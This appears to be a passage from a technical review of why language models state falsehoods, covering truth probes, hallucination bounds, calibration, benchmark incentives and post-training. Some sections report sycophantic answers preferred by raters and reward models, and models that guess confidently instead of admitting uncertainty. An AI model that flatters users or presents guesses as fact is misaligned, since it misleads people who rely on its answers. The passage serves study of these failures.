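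Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method searches for a direction in the network's activity that treats a statement and its negation as opposites, since exactly one of them must be true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can also meet this condition. For example, a probe could accept the statement and reject its negation in every pair that mentions a city, and do the reverse for all other pairs. It would accept exactly one of each pair, regardless of which was true. In their experiments, such methods tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the network's activity.

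Farquhar and colleagues also expect future methods without labels to have trouble separating a model's knowledge from what a simulated character believes. A base model continuing a text by a flat-earther has to track what the flat-earther accepts, and that may be easier to find in the model's activity than the actual shape of the Earth.

Later studies disagree about how general truth encodings are. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction that worked across different factual topics. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between dissimilar ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for the failures. The directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, so a statement's position along one is almost no help in predicting its position along another.

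Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared several kinds of truth, including empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. Probes transferred well between most of them but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The similarity between two probes' directions almost perfectly predicted how well one would work in the other's domain. The researchers conclude that a network contains both general and specialised truth directions. They also found that post-training moves sycophantic lies further away from the other types, so a probe that works on a base model may not work on the assistant built from it.

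*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes also do much worse on statements whose truth takes a few steps to work out. The co-occurrence account would predict this, because a network that finds errors by comparing a statement with a memorised answer has nothing to compare it with when no such answer exists. These probes may therefore detect something closer to agreement with familiar facts than to truth in general.

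### When the false statements agree with each other

In Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus, false texts contain random attributes, but many real falsehoods are systematic. Suppose that every false text draws on one alternative list of facts, with a single wrong attribute for each subject. A model that ignores which list a text follows has an average loss of H(ρ) on the last word, and a model that keeps track of the list has a loss of zero, so the saving is again H(ρ). But at ρ = ½, the two lists are equally common, and swapping which one is true would not change the calculation. The loss rewards the model for telling the lists apart, but not for favouring the true one.

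Krestnikov's small models had a harder task, because nothing in the text indicated whether a correct or an incorrect solution would follow. The largest model in his main experiment gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, but it did not favour them when the errors followed one false rule.

The 59.0% depends on counting all the wrong solutions together. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over ten wrong ones. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any single wrong one, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that his program could have generated, on average 12 per problem. When he compared the correct solution with only the wrong solution in the corpus, the same model gave the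 correct one a higher probability 87.4% of the time. Studies that use only such comparisons can make a small preference for truth look very large.

The small preference appeared again on a second corpus, where the correct solutions received 59.4%. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference on the main corpus. This is partly because small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that appear nowhere in their training text, which could hide a weak preference.

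Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution more weight than its frequency would predict. With two random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies would give the correct one 33.3%, but this model gave it 44.9%. With four errors, it gave 36.1% instead of 20%. When the errors followed a single false rule, however, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons if 60% of the texts followed that rule, and in 90% if 80% did. These comparisons are fair because a single rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.

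Krestnikov found that models trained on ordinary prose also showed no preference for truth over consistent errors. He replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

### The compression explanation and its withdrawal

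Krestnikov first explained the difference by compression. A model with a low loss can encode its corpus in few bits, and by the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the shortest total length, counting both the rules and whatever they leave unexplained. The correct rules of arithmetic are short and cover every problem, while random errors have to be listed one by one. But a consistent false rule can be as short as the correct one. If training favoured shorter descriptions, it would favour correct answers over random errors but not over errors that follow such a rule.

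This fits the main results, but it also implies that correct solutions should gain more as the false system becomes longer to describe. In the first test of this, Krestnikov used several false rules in the corpus, picking one at random for each problem. When he went from one rule to two, the share of comparisons won by the correct solution rose from 47% to 79%, but this came from splitting the probability among more wrong solutions. When he added up all the false solutions, the correct solution's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two, and 38.7% with ten.

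In the second test, Krestnikov used a single false rule that contained a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. As the table grew, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when he compared it only with the false solution in the corpus. When he compared it with all the false solutions the rule could give with that table, its share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. He withdrew the claim that the preference for correct answers grows with the length of the false system. He still considers compression a reasonable interpretation, but not a cause he has measured.

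Another experiment suggests that the predictability of the errors matters instead. Krestnikov scored the correct solution against the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem and changed only the rule for choosing which one appeared in the corpus. When the choice was random, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, which a model can learn, the share dropped to 43.1% to 44.7%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47.6% to 49.2%.

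These models still gave the correct solution between 64% and 72% of the probability when it was compared only with the particular error that the corpus used, so they had not simply come to prefer the false answer. The correct solution had become less probable relative to the whole set of errors. The models may also have been less sure of the arithmetic, since the two kinds of corpus contained different problems, and the saved results can't rule this out. The experiment used artificial mathematics and only two training runs for most of the largest models, so it is a reason to look at predictability more closely but does not establish a law.

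If the result holds for web text, the most harmful falsehoods in a corpus are those that a model can predict from a general rule or that many writers share. A developer therefore can't rely on a large and varied corpus to cancel out a popular myth.

### Switching between what is true and what sounds true

The results so far suggest that a model may learn a truth encoding and keep it. But in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the use of such knowledge can come and go during training. They tested copies saved partway through training from two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, with up to 70 billion parameters.

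In one of their tests, the prompt begins with correctly labeled claims that are true if they sound true and false if they sound false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then has to label a claim whose truth is surprising, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. (Sunrises on Mercury are about 176 Earth days apart, and the planet goes round the Sun in 88.) The test includes 287 claims of this kind and 277 based on common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will get these wrong.

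Even after training on trillions of tokens, the models repeatedly switched between answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true. Wen and colleagues show this in graphs without giving a summary figure. Their clearest numbers come from a related test, in which the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on until the final sum breaks the pattern. The copy of OLMo 3 32B saved after 2.17 trillion tokens got 81% of the final sums right. At 2.19 trillion tokens it got none right, because it continued the pattern, and at 2.21 trillion it got 81.7% right. Meanwhile, the pretraining loss and the scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed smooth.

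The swings also appear in the probabilities of the answers, so scoring answers as right or wrong doesn't fully explain them. A single further training step hardly changed the behaviour, even with a high learning rate, so the swings aren't noise from one update to the next. Averaging five saved copies of the model reduced the swings in the sums test but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for a network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which dominate. In a small experiment, they could steer the model towards either behaviour by selecting training data according to its earlier effect on the sums test. They didn't try this with the truth test.

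In the truth test, the true claims in the examples at the start of the prompt are also the plausible ones, so the examples fit both "say what is true" and "say what sounds right". The switches are changes in which of these tasks the model infers, and they don't show that it forgets facts and learns them again. The corpus has the same ambiguity, since most statements that sound true are true. Both readings predict nearly all of the text equally well, so a model could move from one to the other without a visible change in its loss.

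Larger models used the general solution more often, though they still switched between solutions on harder tasks. A saved copy that did well on one set of questions did not reliably do well on another. Even scores on two sets of film reviews with deliberately reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43. A developer therefore can't use loss to identify a model that goes by truth rather than plausibility, and has to test each saved copy on claims where the two differ.

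## Why a model that fits its corpus still states falsehoods

Krestnikov's models learned false answers from the wrong solutions in their corpus, but Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even a corpus without errors would produce a model that makes them. They assume that every document is true, and prove that a model which predicts the corpus well must still invent certain kinds of facts at a certain rate. With two co-authors, they later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

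### A birthday that no document gives

Suppose a model has to continue "Anna Berg's birthday is", and no document in its training data gives the date. Leaving aside leap years and small seasonal differences, the best prediction gives each day a probability of 1/365. The loss is then log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, whatever the true date. Training favours this even spread because putting half of the probability on 7 March and spreading the rest evenly would raise the average loss to about 9.5 bits, since 7 March is the right day for only one such person in 365.

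To write the sentence, a program has to draw one date. If it writes "Anna Berg's birthday is 7 March", the statement is false with probability 364/365, or 99.7%, even though the model has predicted as well as it can. Always taking the most probable date doesn't help, because all the dates are equally probable.

Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because reviewers called it divine. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, even if the user wanted "salad". But if a model makes up whole sentences like this about real people, nearly all of the sentences will be false. The result covers only arbitrary facts like these, which nobody can work out from other facts. It doesn't cover arithmetic, for example, because a model can learn the rules of addition and apply them to new numbers.

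### Writing true statements and recognising them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects the rate of false statements to an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. In a hypothetical test, half the texts come from the same source as the corpus, and are therefore valid, while the other half are drawn uniformly at random from E.

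A language model can take this test without further training. It labels a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, and as false otherwise. For any model and any error-free source of text,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the share of texts in the test that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
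- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones.
- δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts that it would label valid and how often such texts occur in the source.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. A false text above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

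Below the threshold, the model's mistakes are valid texts that it labels false. If these make up a share b of the source, they make up b/2 of the test. The model generates texts below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. False texts account for the rest, which is at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

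Now suppose that people ask a model for birthdays, and that it knows 80% of them for certain but has no information about the rest. With questions, the threshold is 1 divided by the number of false answers, here 1/364. For an unknown birthday, every date has a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the model labels all 365 dates false. It is wrong about the true date each time. These true dates are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. There is one valid date for every 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The only answers above the threshold are the known birthdays, which account for 80% of the answers both in the source and from the model, so δ is zero. The bound is

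err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 0.003 − 0 = 0.197

The true error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

δ is a measure of calibration, and the cross-entropy loss pushes it towards zero. Suppose a model writes texts from above the threshold too often. Multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly below 1, and rescaling so that everything still adds up to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier, ignoring its sign. If the network is able to make such an adjustment, δ has to be zero where the loss is lowest. This is a much weaker condition than matching the corpus. Even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would meet it.

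### Facts that appear once

To apply the bound, we need to know how many facts the training data lacks. We can't count these directly, but we can estimate them with a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one document from the collection at random, the remaining documents lack its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. The share of documents whose fact appears once therefore estimates the chance that the next document will contain a new fact.

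If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. In the proof of this rule, the errors come from people whose birthday never appeared, not from those whose birthday appeared once, since a model may have memorised those dates. The proof uses the facts seen once only to estimate how common the people with unseen birthdays are. The rule assumes that people appear in the questions as often as in the documents.

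The full theorem has further terms. If s is the share of N training examples whose fact appears only once, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, this bound guarantees an error rate of at least only 7.7% for a million examples, but at least 18.0% for 100 million. The "at least 20%" is therefore a rounded figure for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about s. For 100 million examples, that limit is 20.1%, so the bound can't be raised much.

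Nobody knows s for most kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what and where might be unique, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about meals. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings also contain many facts that appear nowhere else. Capitals of countries appear repeatedly, so s is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the work in Nature, reports that an empirical study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirms the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

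Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain this way. Most publications appear many times on the web, in lists of references, CVs and library catalogues, so s should be low. Yet made-up references have been among the best-known hallucinations. This is consistent with the bound, which is only a minimum, but something else must cause most of these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles, in which case looking them up in a database would help even if it contained only training data.

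### Three ways to avoid the errors

A model whose probabilities exactly matched an error-free source would never write a false statement. It would give Anna Berg's true birthday a probability of 1, but learning everyone's birthday would take far more data than any corpus contains.

A model that only repeated its training documents word for word would also make no errors, but it would never write the true texts it hadn't seen. If these make up 20% of the source, its δ is 0.2, and the bound no longer requires any errors.

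The third way is to decline to answer. Suppose the model from the birthday example says "I don't know" for the 20% of people whose birthdays it doesn't know, while the source always gives a date. If "I don't know" counts as valid, the model assigns above-threshold probability to all of its own answers but to only 80% of the source's. δ is again 0.2, which cancels the 0.2 from the classification errors. But pretraining penalises this behaviour. If the model put 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the rest over the dates, its loss would increase by 3.3 bits each time a document gave the date.

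Hallucination on arbitrary facts therefore follows from limited data combined with calibration, so the theorem doesn't show that every language model must hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise returns "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it would be very poor at predicting text.

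Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus doesn't solve the problem either. If half the documents about people like Anna say the birthday is unknown, a calibrated model will say so about half the time and make up a date the other half. It has learned how often writers don't know the birthday, which is different from recognising when its own training data doesn't include it.

The theorem also doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. The same bound would apply to a system that produced a complete answer in one step, if it fitted the same source equally well, so LeCun's proposed redesign would not prevent these errors by itself.

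A model can also fail on questions whose answers are in its data or follow from a rule. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older kind that predicts each word from only the two before it. The correct completion of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and for the same sentence about a man it is "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so a trigram model gives the same probabilities for the next word and is wrong at least half the time on average, however much text it was trained on.

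"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a similar weakness in DeepSeek-V3, which answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing, spells the word out and reliably counts one D. A better method corrects this error without adding any facts, but it could not supply an unknown birthday.

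### How well calibrated base models are

The argument assumes that base models are calibrated, meaning that answers they give a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. The whole answer to such a question is one token (A, B, C or D), so the model's confidence is easy to measure.

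A model can word the same answer to an open question in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token probability shows how sure it is of Paris. Calibration over tokens also proves little about whether a model's statements are true. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models are naturally calibrated in this sense, although they mostly produce gibberish.

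Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, then checked whether that group's answer was right. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 70%. The researchers, at Apple, ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

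Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they got fewer answers right. A model can be well calibrated even if it is usually wrong. In the birthday example, a model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated because it is right one time in 365.

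Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result with an argument similar to the one about δ. Suppose that a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Moving 10 percentage points from the top answer to the others would reduce its loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Pretraining should find this improvement if it is easy to learn. But the network has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it must in effect be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes them.

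If this is right, calibration should fail when a model can't predict its own answer in advance, as when it works through a mathematics problem in writing. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models that reasoned first, which were underconfident on mathematics. On the school-level problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but too few of the 50 samples gave it. The researchers also trained a small add-on for some of the models to predict the distribution of answers from the question alone, and models for which this worked well tended to be better calibrated. Parts of the theory remain unproven, and the tests covered only four sets of questions. The researchers also expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, because its questions about common misconceptions are unlike ordinary text.

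A stricter test is whether a model's probabilities match the corpus in each context. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, could check this for the Pythia models because their corpus is public. He sampled about 84,000 strings of different lengths and frequencies, counted the tokens that followed each string in the corpus, and compared their frequencies with the models' probabilities. He measured the difference on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

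For a fifth of the sample, the difference was at most 0.0056, almost a perfect match. These were mostly templates and code that always continue the same way. Many of the worst matches were strings that appeared only once or twice. For these strings, the model gave little probability to the one continuation in the corpus, which is sensible if many others would have been just as natural.

More surprisingly, the models also did badly on some very common strings that can continue in many ways. One is a line of code that comes just before a name chosen by the programmer. It appears 14,151 times in the corpus, yet the difference was 0.79 for the largest model. The entropy of the real continuations was 8.3 bits, about the same as for an unknown birthday, while the entropy of the model's prediction was 10.0 bits. Among common strings, the predictions generally matched the real continuations less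 closely when those continuations were more uncertain, although the match was better for longer strings.

Izzo's finding is compatible with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, because calibration only requires confidence and accuracy to agree on average over many questions. But Izzo's finding means we can't assume a base model reproduces the corpus frequencies in any particular context. The Pythia models are also small by current standards, and their developers set up the two largest incorrectly at the start of training. Neither study measured δ. Kalai and colleagues note that this would be easy, since it only requires comparing how often real texts and the model's own texts exceed the threshold.

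### Why the false sentence sounds certain

When a model continues "Anna Berg's birthday is", it writes in the confident style of people who knew the date, just as the clinic model wrote like the doctors. Suppose 99% of such sentences in the corpus give a date without a hedge such as "probably". A calibrated model will then state a date without a hedge 99% of the time, even though it gives each particular date a probability of only about 0.3%. Both probabilities are right, but the reader can't tell from the wording that the stated date is improbable.

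Once the program has drawn 7 March as Anna's birthday, the model may assign a probability close to 1 to text saying she is a Pisces, treating its own guess as evidence, as the clinic model did.

The model's uncertainty remains in its probabilities, and repeated sampling can reveal it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. One answer alone would not have shown that the model was guessing. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence that they are correct, since a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time.

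### Tests that reward guessing

DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, which could in principle have taught it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think that finished assistants keep guessing partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, so even guessing a birthday, with q = 1/365, scores better on average than abstaining. Developers choose data, methods and models by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

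The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores zero, the expected score of an answer is

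q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The 2026 version calls a test with a stated rule like this an "open rubric".

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions alone, then added an instruction to always make a best guess because wrong answers carry no penalty.

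| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The ordinary test therefore penalised GPT-5-mini for abstaining rather than for being less able to answer the questions.

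The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in four frontier models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. Without a stated scoring rule, this reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also improved. In the version with no penalty, the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly.

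These results show that the scoring rule can change which model or method looks best. They don't show that new scoring rules would lead developers to produce models that hallucinate less, because the researchers only gave new instructions to models that were already trained. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, whose models are ranked on benchmarks.

The experiments also suggest that incentives are only part of the problem. When the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four models without the consistency check still guessed so often that they scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. To respond sensibly to a penalty, a model has to be able to estimate how likely it is to be right.

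Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so ordinary tests are closer to real use. Their three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out useful answers such as "sometime in autumn". Scoring a model's stated confidence would not be enough, because a model that was always wrong but reported 0% confidence would have no calibration error. Better search wouldn't remove the incentive to guess, since some questions have no answer that anyone can find.

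Some developers and researchers have started to count errors and abstentions separately. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *I-CALM* (2026) studies incentives for models to abstain based on their confidence, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats abstention as a decision a model can be trained to make.

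## How training after pretraining changes the objective

Pretraining penalises a model for answering "I don't know" where the corpus gives a date. Later training can reward that answer, because developers then choose what to score. They can train the model on answers they have selected, answers people prefer, or answers a program has checked. All three methods move the model's probabilities away from the frequencies in the corpus, but they don't always make true answers more likely.

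### What each stage rewards

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with chosen answers. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write its objective as maximising

Σ log π(y | x)

over all pairs of a prompt x and an answer y, where π is the model's probability. Split into tokens, this is the cross-entropy loss of pretraining with different writers. If 95 of 100 chosen answers name Canberra as Australia's capital, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.95. The model is still a predictor, but of a small group of careful writers.

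Careful writers can cause the same problem as the doctors' unrecorded test. If a writer looks up Anna Berg's birthday and puts it in a training example, a model that doesn't know the date learns to state one anyway. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that fine-tuning on little-known facts may encourage hallucination.

Preference training starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then usually fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that

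P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

and train the language model to write answers with high scores. This rewards whatever made people choose an answer, and accuracy counts only if they notice it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake to a correct one.

In mathematics and programming, a program can grade the model's answers. It compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward measures correctness directly, but only for what the program checks, so a solution with two errors that cancel out still gets the full reward.

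### The reward calculation

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Let p be the base model's probabilities and π those of the model in training. The objective is then to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ p)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The best possible π is

π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/p(y)] + β ln Z, and put that into the objective. The result is β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

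Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.8 to Canberra and 0.2 to Sydney. If β is 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e², or about 7.39, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Reward | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 for Canberra | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 for Sydney, from a mistaken grader | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The mathematics treats a correct grader and a mistaken one alike. With β at 0.25, the mistaken grader would bring Sydney to 0.93.

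The formula also limits what a reward can do. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero, and one with a probability of one in a million rises only to about seven in a million. According to the formula, then, reward training only changes how often the model gives answers that the base model could already give. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because some developers leave out the penalty and because a network that changes its answer to one problem also changes its answers to others. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether reward training adds abilities.

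### Many tries with the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their reward-trained versions by sampling many answers to each problem from each model. It measures pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single try succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries on average therefore has a 0.01 chance of solving it in one try and a 0.92 chance of solving it at least once in 256.

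The reward-trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 tries. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes a model find its solutions more efficiently, but that the base model limits which problems it can solve.

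A model that tries often enough might guess a final answer without solving the problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers. Of 25 school problems that it rarely answered correctly, 24 had at least one valid solution. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

Mathematics and code are common in pretraining text, so base models may be unusually good at them. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead examines tasks in which a model has to use tools over several turns, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. It compares 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks. With up to 128 tries at each shopping task, Google's Gemma-4-31B completed over 85% of the tasks before post-training and 56% after it.

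Changes in how consistently the model completed each task explain the drop. Before post-training, it completed 87.6% of the shopping tasks on some tries but not others, and never completed the remaining 12.4%. Afterwards, it completed 30.0% on some tries but not others, always completed 26.0%, and never completed 44.0%. Accuracy can rise even as coverage falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on one try in ten, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, but its coverage at 128 tries falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

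Oh and colleagues' measure of this loss was positive at 128 tries in 36 of the 42 combinations. The comparison is limited because the base models needed a special prompt and a tolerant program to interpret their actions, and the post-trained models had their long reasoning switched off. The exact post-training recipes are also unknown, so reward training may not account for all of the loss.

### Sharpening without a reward

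If reward training only makes a base model's likely answers more likely, sampling differently from the base model should give the same gain. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports a method that samples whole answers in proportion to their base-model probability raised to a power. Without further training the base model, this method matched or sometimes beat a reward-trained model on reasoning tasks.

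*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) connects this method to the reward formula. If the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability, with no grader involved, the best solution is p raised to the power 1 + 1/β, rescaled. With a power of 4, Canberra's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.996. But if 60% of writers had put Sydney, the same method would raise Sydney's from 0.6 to 0.84. Like a low sampling temperature, it amplifies whatever the model already favours. It differs from low-temperature sampling for long answers, because a likely first step can lead only to unlikely continuations.

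Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 questions from the American competition AIME. The base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, solved 10.0% of them per try, and its reward-trained version solved 19.3%. Power sampling did not consistently improve accuracy on these questions, although it had raised accuracy by two to four percentage points on an easier set.

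They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the trained model's gain. So the reward had changed which token ranked first at a small number of positions, rather than only making the base model's existing first choices more probable. The better tokens need not have been new options, since the base model may already have ranked them a close second. With 256 tries per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It has to run both models at every token, so it is useful for diagnosis but impractical for regular use.

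### Problems the base model could not solve

Ordinary reward training has a blind spot, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe with the formula of a common algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and each answer's influence on training is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the spread of the rewards

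with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 0.08% chance of a success in a group of eight.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most of the training effort in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) goes to problems the model can already solve in some of its tries. A model that solves a problem on one try in eight is almost certain to solve it within 256 tries. More training on that problem can't improve coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in a given number of tries, but it can reduce the variety of the model's answers. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, accuracy on two harder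 benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so total coverage fell despite the gain. This weakens Yue's inference from falling coverage. It doesn't refute the view that rewards only change proportions, because a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems without any success, coverage rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks.

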